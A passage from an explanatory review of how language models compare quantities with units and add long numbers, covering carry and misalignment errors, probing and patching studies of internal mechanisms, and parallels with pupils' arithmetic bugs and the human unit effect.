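A model could produce much of the 76% by confidently getting same-unit pairs right and hardly preferring either answer in the others. The data apparently include same-unit pairs, in which the larger numeral is always the right answer. When the units in a close pair differ, the signs of N and U don't indicate the right answer. Different metric units of length differ at least tenfold, whereas the quantities in a close pair differ by a factor of less than 1.6, so the larger numeral must come with the smaller unit, and N and U conflict whichever quantity is larger.

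In the other regressions, the numeral sign alone and the unit sign alone both predicted preferences on close pairs worse than a constant guess. If one cue had usually determined the preference when the two conflicted, its sign alone should have predicted fairly well, so the cues probably came close to cancelling each other out. The paper doesn't report their weights, so it's unclear which cue has more influence when they conflict.

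Results for the other sets of units are consistent with this. The two signs explained 64% to 72% of the variation on close pairs in the three other settings with four units, but none of it for mixed metric and imperial lengths. That setting has eight units, so pairs with the same unit should be rarer. Another possible reason is that the sign of the unit difference ignores its size, so a metre against a yard is treated like a kilometre against a millimetre. A much larger collection of cues, which included the particular pair of units, explained 64% even in the mixed setting, so the preferences there follow some pattern, but one more complicated than the two signs can describe. Reporting results for pairs with different units separately would show how well the simple formula predicts actual errors.

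### Changing the cues inside the model

The researchers also intervened in the models' activity with distributed alignment search, a form of patching. The method learns which directions in a model's vectors correspond to a chosen quantity, then copies only the activity along those directions from one run to another, so the quantity doesn't have to sit in one neuron or attention head.

For example, the researchers might take the numeral difference from the question about 110 cm and 1.2 m, where it is 1.96, and the unit difference from a question about 5 mm and 3 m, where it is −3. If they insert both into a run on a third question, the model should choose the second quantity, because the two differences add up to −1.04.

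When the researchers intervened in layer 8 of Qwen3-4B-Base, the answer matched the prediction about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In layers 16 and 20, it matched about 94% of the time. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model has just received all the information it needs. When the researchers swapped the two sources or used random directions, the match rate fell to about chance, so the effect depended on the learned directions.

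However, the alternatives also worked fairly well. With questions matched across methods, interventions on numeral and unit differences succeeded 89% of the time in the later layers, compared with 81% for interventions on the two quantities' sizes in a common unit. The methods ranked in the same order in most layers of all six models compared this way.

This is good evidence that the model keeps numeral and unit differences partly separate, but it isn't evidence that the model uses a wrong rule. The prediction in each intervention came from adding the two exact differences, and their sum, the quantity margin, always gives the right answer. A person could compare 110 cm with 1.2 m the same way, by noticing that 110 is about 92 times 1.2 while a metre is 100 times a centimetre. Mistakes arise only if the differences are too coarse or wrongly weighted. Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact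 computation could exist alongside the heuristics.

Writing out steps changes how a model compares lengths. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as longer. The study prints only a few such answers, so it doesn't show how often the conversion succeeds.

### The same quantity in another notation

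If a model handles numerals and units separately, it may solve a problem in one notation and fail it in another. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested this by rewriting each of 3,600 short word problems in one or more equivalent forms. For example, 0.5 became 1/2, 8230 became 8.23 × 10³, 25% became 0.25, 12 became "twelve", and 2 m became 200 cm. The models could write out their working, so they did not have to reach an answer in a single pass.

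The test covered Qwen3.5-4B, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. They answered 97% to nearly 100% of the problems correctly in the original notation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the same problems appeared in another notation. Each figure comes from 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Change of notation | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B (4-bit) | Qwen3.5-9B (8-bit) | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral Small 4 |
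|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | −7.2 | −6.1 | −8.0 | +0.2 | −9.3 |
| Scientific notation | −1.5 | −9.6 | −11.3 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Smaller units | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −2.6 | −28.1 |
| Percentages and decimals | +0.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Number words | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

No notation was hard for every system, which is evidence against a general weakness in representing quantities. The systems rarely gave the same wrong answer in every notation (at most 0.3% of problems). When a system failed on a problem in one notation, it could usually solve it in another.

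The losses on scientific notation looked far worse at first. The prompt specified a final line with a number and a unit, but not how to write the number. The marking program accepted 1.494e4 but not the ordinary form, 1.494 × 10⁴. Under this strict marking, Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5% on problems in scientific notation and GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7%. After Atta-Duncan converted the rejected answers to the accepted form, the scores rose to 99.6% and 98.8%. The strict scores alone could have suggested that the models couldn't use powers of ten.

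Most of the remaining loss in the two Qwen3.5-9B systems came from unfinished answers, so it also had little to do with arithmetic. Both systems wrote much longer answers when a problem used scientific notation, and 85 answers from one and 110 from the other hit the 1,024-token limit before finishing. Among finished answers, accuracy was about 99% for the first system and nearly 100% for the second. The unfinished problems may have been harder than average, so these figures don't show how accurate the systems would have been with a higher limit.

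Mistral Small 4 made real errors with units. It got 301 of the 1,000 problems with converted units wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3630 centimetres but answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

There are many possible wrong answers, so answers that are off by an exact power of ten strongly suggest that the model multiplied correctly but didn't convert the units. It got 98% of the problems about combining volumes right, so it could convert units. But it got only 44% right when it had to multiply a length, and 61% when it had to take a fraction of a capacity.

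Mistral's short answers may help explain this. Its median answer had 12 tokens in the original notation and 11 with converted units, so it usually wrote no extra step for the conversion. Its median answer to a problem with fractions had 109 tokens. All three Qwen systems wrote longer answers when the units changed and lost no accuracy, though the extra length may not be the reason. Still, a model that writes only the multiplication has no written conversion to rely on.

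### How people weigh numerals and units

People also process numerals and units separately. Huber, Bahnmueller and colleagues (2015), in *Testing a model of componential processing of multi-symbol numbers*, asked participants to choose the larger of two physical quantities. They were slower on pairs like 3 cm and 6 mm, where the larger numeral has the smaller unit, than on pairs like 3 mm and 6 cm, where the larger numeral has the larger unit. The delay remained after the researchers controlled for the overall distance between the quantities.

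This is the closest human parallel to the quantity-comparison study. Comparisons are harder for both people and models when the numeral and unit conflict, but the evidence for people is slower responses, while the evidence for models is errors and probabilities. The example of 3 cm and 6 mm is also easy, because one length is five times the other. No one appears to have tested people and models on the same set of close pairs, so it is unknown whether people would get 110 cm and 1.2 m wrong as often as a small model does.

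There is evidence that people actually make mistakes with percentages. A percent sign works like a unit worth one hundredth, so comparing 35% with 0.6 is like comparing 35 cm with 0.6 m. In *Lack of Integrated Number Sense Among College Students*, Schiller, Abreu-Mendoza and colleagues gave such comparisons to 220 undergraduates at one American university and 183 at another. They used the same three pairs of values throughout and changed only the notation.

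| Larger number | Example | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, against a fraction | 60% and 7/20 | 91% | 94% |
| Fraction, against a percentage | 3/5 and 35% | 73% | 75% |
| Percentage, against a decimal | 60% and 0.35 | 94% | 97% |
| Decimal, against a percentage | 0.6 and 35% | 81% | 85% |

The students did better when the percentage was the larger number, so some of them must have been choosing percentages too readily. Schiller and colleagues had expected this because percentages resemble whole numbers. That resemblance connects the error to the whole-number bias that children show with decimals. A third of the students in the first study and 23% in the second fell into groups biased toward percentages. These shares are approximate because different statistical methods gave different numbers of groups. In the first study, another 10% tended to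 choose the fraction.

Atta-Duncan's systems lost little or no accuracy when decimals replaced percentages or the reverse, but they had to calculate with one percentage, not compare it with a decimal. The 36 mixed comparisons that Schiller and colleagues used would be a good test of whether a model shares the students' bias. A model that does should make more errors comparing 0.6 with 35% than comparing 60% with 0.35.

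Larger numerals also influence people's impressions of an amount, even when they aren't working out which of two amounts is larger. Lembregts and Van Den Bergh (2019), in *Making Each Unit Count*, give the example that a 500 gram box of chocolates seems heavier than a 0.5 kilogram box. Differences can seem larger too. Seven-year and nine-year warranties differ by 2 when stated in years but by 24 when stated in months. Briers, Pandelaere and Lembregts (2011), in *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*, found that such changes of unit made shoppers more likely to choose the higher-quality option. They call this the unit effect and attribute it to people focusing more on the number than on the type of unit.

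A larger numeral doesn't always make a quantity seem larger. *Years, Months, and Days versus 1, 12, and 365* (2011) reports that a change in delivery time from one to three weeks seems bigger than a change from 7 to 21 days because weeks are longer than days. According to *Are All Units Created Equal* (2013), people also rate a product more highly when its good features appear in the units they usually see, even if the numbers are smaller. Schley, Lembregts and Peters (2017) found that the unit effect appears when people see the options together and weakens when they see them one after another. People can ignore the unit in a side-by-side comparison because both options share it.

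These findings resemble cue weighing, but they don't show that people have a misconception about units. Someone may know that 84 months is seven years and still find a difference more impressive when it is given in months. *Is bigger always better*, which tested the effect with carbon emissions in car advertisements, reports that it may even be stronger in people who are good with numbers. A shopper's impression of a warranty also can't be checked against a correct answer, as a model's choice between two lengths can.

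Mistral's missing conversions look more like the unit effect than like a pupil's mistaken belief about decimals, because the model got the number right but did not account for the unit. Remedies for the unit effect might therefore also help the model. Briers and colleagues eliminated the effect by reminding people that the same information could appear in other units, and Shen and Urminsky (2013) reduced people's reliance on the number by printing an unfamiliar unit in larger type. Adding a similar reminder to Mistral's prompt, such as an instruction to convert centimetres to metres before answering, would test whether the model merely overlooks the unit. If the errors by powers of ten persisted, the problem would more likely be the conversion itself.

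## Carrying and alignment errors in long addition

A rule that predicts the exact wrong digits in a sum of two 20-digit numbers is unlikely to succeed by luck, because the sum has an enormous number of possible wrong answers, whereas a comparison of two decimals has only one. Researchers tested such rules on pupils' written arithmetic in the 1970s, long before anyone did the same with language models.

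### Pupils who follow the wrong procedure

A pupil who writes 52 − 37 = 25 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column: 7 − 2 = 5, then 5 − 3 = 2. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes BUGGY, a computer program that imitates pupils with faults like this. BUGGY breaks the correct procedure into small steps and stores wrong versions of many of them. When a wrong version replaces the correct step, the program produces the answers of a pupil who has that fault, or "bug".

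Two of their examples concern carrying. In one, a pupil adds 328 and 917 and gets 1345 instead of 1245. The units make 15, so the pupil writes 5, carries 1, and correctly gets 4 in the tens column. But the pupil then adds the same 1 again in the hundreds column and gets 13 instead of 12. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child who counts carries on their fingers might do this by forgetting to fold the finger back.

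The other example is a boy whose teacher believed for much of the school year that his mistakes were random. When a column came to 10 or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the units digit. On a word problem that required adding 2975 and 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. From the right, his columns added up to 13 (he wrote 1), 9, 17 (he wrote 1 again) and 3. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. He made the same mistake in multiplication. Brown and colleagues came to see pupils as "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure.

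Pupils can also misalign numbers. A pupil who lines them up on the left turns 185 − 13 into 185 − 130 and answers 55.

BUGGY was also a game for training teachers, and one recorded session shows how easily a diagnosis can go wrong. The program gave 17 + 5 = 13 as a sample of an imaginary pupil's work. A team of teachers guessed that the pupil added the carry back into the column it came from, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. That rule does give 13, but it gives 51 for 21 + 39, and the pupil answered 15. Both answers fit the simpler rule of adding all the digits (1 + 7 + 5 = 13 and 2 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 15). The teachers had tried only problems that looked like the first one.

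In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) tried to explain where bugs come from. They proposed that a pupil with an incomplete procedure gets stuck and improvises a way to continue. For example, a pupil who has never learned when to borrow will get stuck on 52 − 37, because the units column requires 2 − 7. One repair is to swap the digits, which gives 25. Another is to decide that taking 7 from 2 leaves nothing, which gives 20. The pupil might also skip the column or abandon the problem. The theory filters out repairs that a pupil would notice were odd, such as leaving a blank in the middle of an answer.

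The theory generated 33 procedures from one version of the correct procedure. Of these, 21 were bugs that researchers had already observed in pupils, ten were new predictions, one was correct, and one was so absurd that the researchers doubted any pupil would use it. But their catalogue contained 89 observed bugs, so the theory accounted for less than a quarter of them.

To be diagnosed, a bug had to reproduce a pupil's answers across a whole test, digit by digit. Some pupils' answers matched one bug on one test and a different bug a few days later. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, an online summary, quotes VanLehn's explanation that the gap in the pupil's procedure stays the same while the repair changes. A pupil who can't borrow might answer 25 to a problem on Monday and 20 to the same problem on Thursday. Many other pupils' answers matched no known bug. According to Orey and Burton (1992),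 in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, diagnostic programs for subtraction failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Pupils usually start with the units, so they know what to carry when they reach the next column. A language model that writes only the answer starts at the left and can't revise what it has written, so it has to work out the carry into each column before writing the digits to its right. People can add from the left too, but in the method that Brown and colleagues describe, they write the carries on a separate line and add them in afterwards.

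In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google gave each model 100 sums of two random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer, and a response counted as correct if any number in it was the right total. Even with this lenient marking, every model without access to code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe the models of late 2026.

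Two kinds of error were especially common. In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit from the left is off by one because the model carried from a column that totals exactly 9, or failed to carry from one that totals exactly 10. These totals include any carry from further right. In 142 + 253 = 395, for example, the tens column totals 9, so a model that carries from it will start its answer with 4 instead of 3. A model that fails to carry from the ones column of 11 + 19 will start its answer with 2 instead of 3.

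In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, the sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched any sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

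| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Most common shift | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Mixed directions | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also produced answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

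Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result wrongly.

### Tokens and misalignment

In the five models with a consistent pattern, the most common shift was exactly one token. This suggests that the models lose their place in a sequence of tokens, and that the size of the error depends on how many digits a token holds.

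GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was divisible by three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so any other length leaves a short token at the end, which seems to make misalignment more likely. This comparison is more convincing than one between different models because only the length of the numbers changes.

Models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so reading one digit at a time is not necessarily better. Having more tokens to keep track of may explain these errors, but the cause is uncertain because these models also differ from the others in their training.

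In an earlier experiment, summarized by Bie and colleagues, Singh and Strouse (2024) used separators to make GPT-4 group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567. Accuracy improved, and the errors had depended more on a digit's position than on the difficulty of the sum. Grouping from the right gives each token a place value fixed by its position from the end of the number. A seven-digit number still contains a short token, but it comes first. If separators also removed GPT-5's disadvantage at lengths such as seven, the cause would be the place values rather than the short tokens themselves.

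### Carrying errors as coin tosses

Bie and colleagues propose a very simple account of close-carry errors. Each time the model reaches a close carry, it has the same probability p of getting it wrong, regardless of what happened earlier. The probability of getting all n close carries right is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 0.02 and n = 15, this is 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. A model that gets 98% of close carries right would therefore fail on about one such sum in four. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum typically has about 15.

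To test the idea, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, leaving out those that a model got wrong in some other way. They chose p for each model to match its error rate and looked at where the first error occurred. If errors are independent, the probability of getting i close carries right and then failing is p(1 − p)ⁱ. With p = 0.02, the first error would fall on the first close carry in 2.0% of sums and on the fifteenth in 1.5%, so first errors should be spread almost evenly.

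The observed positions were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail on the last close carry, which is consistent with their greater accuracy on the final digits in general.

This is good evidence that one close carry has little effect on the next, but the errors could still have a pattern. If something about the digits made certain close carries difficult, random sums would scatter those carries evenly, and the positions of the errors would still look random.

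### The carry as a noisy quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the digits do matter, and that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential, then rounds it down to a whole number. The carry potential is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for a carry into the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6, and the full answer is 651.

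Suppose the model's estimate contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The estimate 1.51 is safe, because the noise would have to move it by about half a unit to change the carry. In 142 + 253, the potential is 9/10 + 5/100 = 0.95, so an upward error of only 0.05 produces a false carry. If σ = 0.1, that error is half a standard deviation, and the model would start its answer with 4 instead of 3 in about 31% of such cases. If σ = 0.05, it would do so in about 16%.

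This explains why errors should cluster at close carries. In a sum of two numbers, a column total of 9 means the potential is at least 0.9 but less than 1, and a total of 10 means it is at least 1 but less than 1.1. The close carries that Bie and colleagues counted are therefore exactly the cases where the potential is within 0.1 of the threshold.

Wen and colleagues tested the account on Qwen3-4B, a small model with one token per digit, using 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Errors of one unit were most common when the potential was close to a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. The best fit came from σ ≈ 0.05, and the predicted curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

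They also trained probes on the model's last layer while it was producing one of the middle digits:

| What the probe had to read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit that the model was about to write | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.60% |
| Carry into the column | 96.84% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
| Whether the model was about to make an error | 82.41% |

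The probe for the correct digit did well partly because the model's own digit was usually right, but Wen and colleagues also used probes to improve the model's answers. Their method reads the column sum and the carry potential separately and checks whether the model's digit is compatible with both. For example, if the column sum is 5 and the estimated potential is 1.51, the digit should be 6, and the method replaces any other digit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%.

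That improvement only weakly supports the carry potential. A single probe trained to read the correct digit directly raised accuracy almost as much, to 89.13%. The method also allows for an error of 0.1 in the estimated potential. When the estimate is 0.95, it accepts a carry of either 0 or 1, so it does not correct the cases that the noise is supposed to make difficult.

In a further test, the researchers supplied the true carry and let the probe read only the column sum, and 96.0% of digits were correct. When they instead supplied the true column sum and let the probe read the carry potential, 90.5% were correct. The model evidently represents the column sum more reliably than the carry.

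Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's last layer from the pattern for one carry towards the pattern for the next. Answers near the boundary changed after a small push, while those further from it needed a larger push. This fits a continuous scale, but the two patterns also belonged to different output digits, 4 and 5, so the push should change the answer however the model had worked out the carry.

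The noise account and the coin-toss account differ on which close carries are hard. On the coin-toss account, all close carries are equally likely to cause an error. On the noise account, the average risk across random close carries is about 4σ when σ is small, so an average of 2% requires a σ of about 0.005. At that noise level, a potential of 0.95 would almost never produce a false carry, while one of 0.995 would produce one 16% of the time. About 98% of the errors should then fall on the 10% of close carries where the correct answer contains two nines in a row, or where a column total of 10 leaves a zero that is followed by another zero. Sorting the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 by the next digit of the correct answer would show which account fits that model better.

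### How far ahead a model looks

Baeumel and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Bie and colleagues, offer another explanation, based on smaller models adding several three-digit numbers. They attribute the errors to the models' limited lookahead, which is too short to predict carries that cascade from one column to the next.

Suppose a model predicts each carry using only the digits in the next column to the right. In a sum of two numbers, digits that total 10 or more always produce a carry, and digits that total 8 or less never do. If they total 9, the carry depends on the column after that. With three numbers, a carry of up to 2 can arrive from further right, so totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all ambiguous. That would help explain why adding more numbers makes the task harder.

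Look-ahead and noise predict many of the same errors, but their predictions differ for 150 + 150 and 145 + 256. The potentials for the hundreds are 1.00 and 1.01, so a model with noisy estimates should miss the carry about equally often in both sums. A model that looks one column ahead should have no trouble with 150 + 150, because 5 + 5 always carries, but should have trouble with 145 + 256, because 4 + 5 carries only if the units carry. Capable models rarely fail on sums this short, so a real test would place the same digits in the middle of much longer numbers.

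The evidence so far doesn't show whether noise or a short look-ahead causes the errors. Noise would produce the peaks that Wen and colleagues found near whole numbers, but a short look-ahead would also put many errors there. Both could be causes if a model attends less to distant columns and so estimates their contribution poorly.

### Errors that grow with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, disagree more directly with the coin-toss account. They report that a formula with independent errors, like (1 − p)ⁿ but with one chance of error per answer token, does not fit their data well. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention at every token add up over a long problem, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

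Their formula for accuracy on a problem of length c is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The number r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. If q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The two accounts predict very different curves, even if they agree at one length. The table assumes that both give 74% for a sum of 75 digits:

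| Length of the numbers | Independent errors | Accumulating errors, with q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 86% | 99.5% |
| 75 digits | 74% | 74% |
| Twice as long | 55% | 28% |

When errors accumulate, short sums are almost perfectly safe and accuracy then collapses quickly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and let the models reason before answering. On ordinary addition, the formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic. They suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths. To test this, they told the models to split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a fixed series of steps, without calling the task addition. The formula then fitted Pro as well.

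The evidence that attention causes the errors is indirect, because it comes from how accuracy falls with length. The formula also has two adjustable numbers, which give it some freedom to fit the data. A version in which the error's variance grows in proportion to length, as it would if the inaccuracies were unrelated to each other, fitted comparably well. The researchers preferred the version with c² because its values of q were easier to interpret.

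Raju and Netrapalli's results conflict less with those of Bie and colleagues than it first appears. Bie and colleagues examined only close-carry errors in sums with 15 close carries. They showed that the risk stays roughly constant from one close carry to the next within such a sum, but it could still be higher in longer sums. Raju and Netrapalli counted every kind of error, including any misalignments, and their models could write out intermediate steps. Fitting p separately for sums with 5, 15 and 25 close carries would show whether p rises with length.

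### Bugs, slips and close carries

A pupil could also write 142 + 253 = 495, and nobody could tell that answer from a model's without seeing the next few sums. A pupil with a faulty rule for carrying will fail whenever the rule applies, and even a pupil whose bugs change from week to week will keep getting stuck at the same missing step. A model with p = 0.02 gets 49 of every 50 close carries right, so no rule of the form "carry when the column makes 9" can describe what it does.

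Close-carry errors are more like careless slips, but they cluster at column totals of 9 and 10. It's unclear whether people's slips do the same, and Brown and VanLehn's catalogue is no help here because they set slips aside to study bugs.

Misalignment looks more like a bug, since both pupils and models add digits from the wrong columns. But a pupil who lines numbers up on the left misaligns them only when they have different lengths, and the two numbers had the same length in all 10,000 sums that Bie and colleagues used. A sum such as 185 + 13 would better test whether a model follows the same rule as the pupil, because aligning the numbers on the left gives 315.

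Models can learn stable wrong rules, however. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on pupils' algebra mistakes, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 2(3x + 4) becomes 6x + 4. After training on enough worked solutions containing the mistakes, the models reproduced many of these errors at least 90% of the time. They also began to fail on problems where the mistake didn't apply, unless the training included correct examples. When trained on only the wrong final answers, they reproduced the mistakes less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. So a language model can have something like a pupil's bug, but the errors in long addition don't look like one.

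The remedies differ as well. A pupil who never learned to borrow needs to learn that step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy still fell as the numbers grew, even when the prompt gave every step of the addition procedure. Letting it run code helped much more, because Python did the carrying.

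## How models compute sums and products internally

In long addition, a model makes carrying errors while it writes the answer token by token. But for a short sum such as 36 + 59, Llama-3.1-8B writes the whole answer as one token, in a single pass. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that it still correctly answers 98% of sums of two numbers below 100.

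Researchers who have looked inside several models found that they don't add the way a pupil does on paper. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 and forgets to carry the 1 answers 85. If models used the same method, their mistakes should cluster on sums that need a carry.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to do this.

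Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely outputs. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder, or when the two numbers are equal. No single neuron computes 226 − 68, but each makes some answers slightly more likely, and together they make 158 the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

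Suppose, for 36 + 59, that one neuron promotes results from 90 to 100, another promotes multiples of 5, and a third promotes odd numbers. Only 95 fits all three. If the range neuron is too weak, the model might answer 85. If the multiple-of-5 neuron is too weak, the model might answer 93, and without the odd-number neuron it might answer 90 or 100. This account therefore allows many wrong answers, and predicting which one the model gives requires knowing the strength of the neurons.

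The researchers tested the idea by ablation, switching off all the neurons of one type, such as those for even first numbers, and retesting the model on problems it had been getting right. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. They also switched off, for each problem, the neurons whose patterns it fitted. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

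These ablations are better evidence than the labels. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic, but they had hundreds of candidate patterns and required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and the problems that fitted the pattern. For a pattern like "the first number is even", which covers half of all problems, a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap by about 50%. Some of the labels may therefore mean little, but not most of them, because switching off neurons by label hurt accuracy on the matching problems in particular.

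The bag of heuristics explains Llama's successes better than its failures. The researchers expected Llama to fail on problems that too few heuristics covered, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. Total support for the correct answer was lower on the problems it got wrong, but only slightly.

### Adding by rotation

Levy and Geva read separate digits from circles in a model's activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark later began with how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, stores a number. They fitted each number to a position on a straight line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360 × a/T degrees. As a increases, the point moves along the line and around the circles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix.

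Researchers call such repeating components Fourier features, after the mathematics of breaking a pattern down into waves. They make addition easy, because adding two numbers means adding their angles:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
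| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The position on the line is accurate enough to rule out 195.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the same method in a small network trained on clock-style arithmetic and contrasts it with a slide rule, which adds numbers by laying lengths end to end. A slide rule has to be very precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's internal representations of numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but when they added along it, fewer than 20% of sums with answers up to 100 came out right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The circle with period 10 tolerates small errors, as separate digits do.

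To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with one number changed and patched in the fitted helix for the original number. This had 86% of the effect of patching in the model's real activity, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing everything the model had stored about the number. These results are strong evidence that the model encodes numbers on circles, but weaker evidence that it adds them by rotation. The researchers suspect that the network uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not find where it does so.

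This use of circles should also make errors of exactly 10 common. The numbers 85 and 105 have the same positions as 95 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle with period 100 and the line distinguish them from 95. GPT-J got 19.5% of its sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was too small by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too large by exactly 10 in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the imbalance to a general tendency toward smaller answers.

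A pupil who forgets to carry would also answer 85. If GPT-J were making that mistake, its answers should be 10 too small mainly when the units add up to 10 or more. But the researchers found that it was no less prone to the error on sums like 32 + 54, which involve no carry. So the same wrong answer to the same problem can have different causes in a child and a model, and here the evidence comes from the model's errors as well as its internals.

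### A rough estimate and a last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are easier to interpret than single neurons, and traced how the features influence each other. They found two parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

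This process has no carry step, because the rough estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, since anything between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

The path for the last digit relies on something like a memorized addition table, and mathematically it has to. A single unit that adds a signal from each number and activates when the total is above zero can't detect "the sum is 5". If it activates for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also activate for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four signals. The network therefore first needs units for particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9, and can then pool them.

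The researchers tested the two paths by interfering with them. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, and when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. Both answers are still in the nineties, which supports the separation of the two paths. The experiment is weaker evidence for any exact account of what happens within them. The 98 could mean that the 9 replaced the missing 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same substitution in the second case would have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

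The table compares the mistakes to expect on 36 + 59 under each account.

| Method | What goes wrong | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| School method | The pupil forgets the carry | 85 |
| Bag of heuristics | One or more cues are too weak | 85, 90, 93 or 100, among others |
| Rotation on circles | The model misreads the circle with period 100 | 85 or 105 |
| Estimate and last digit | The estimate is off by more than 5 | 85 or 105 |
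| Estimate and last digit | The last-digit path fails | Another number in the nineties, such as 98 |

### One mechanism seen at different levels

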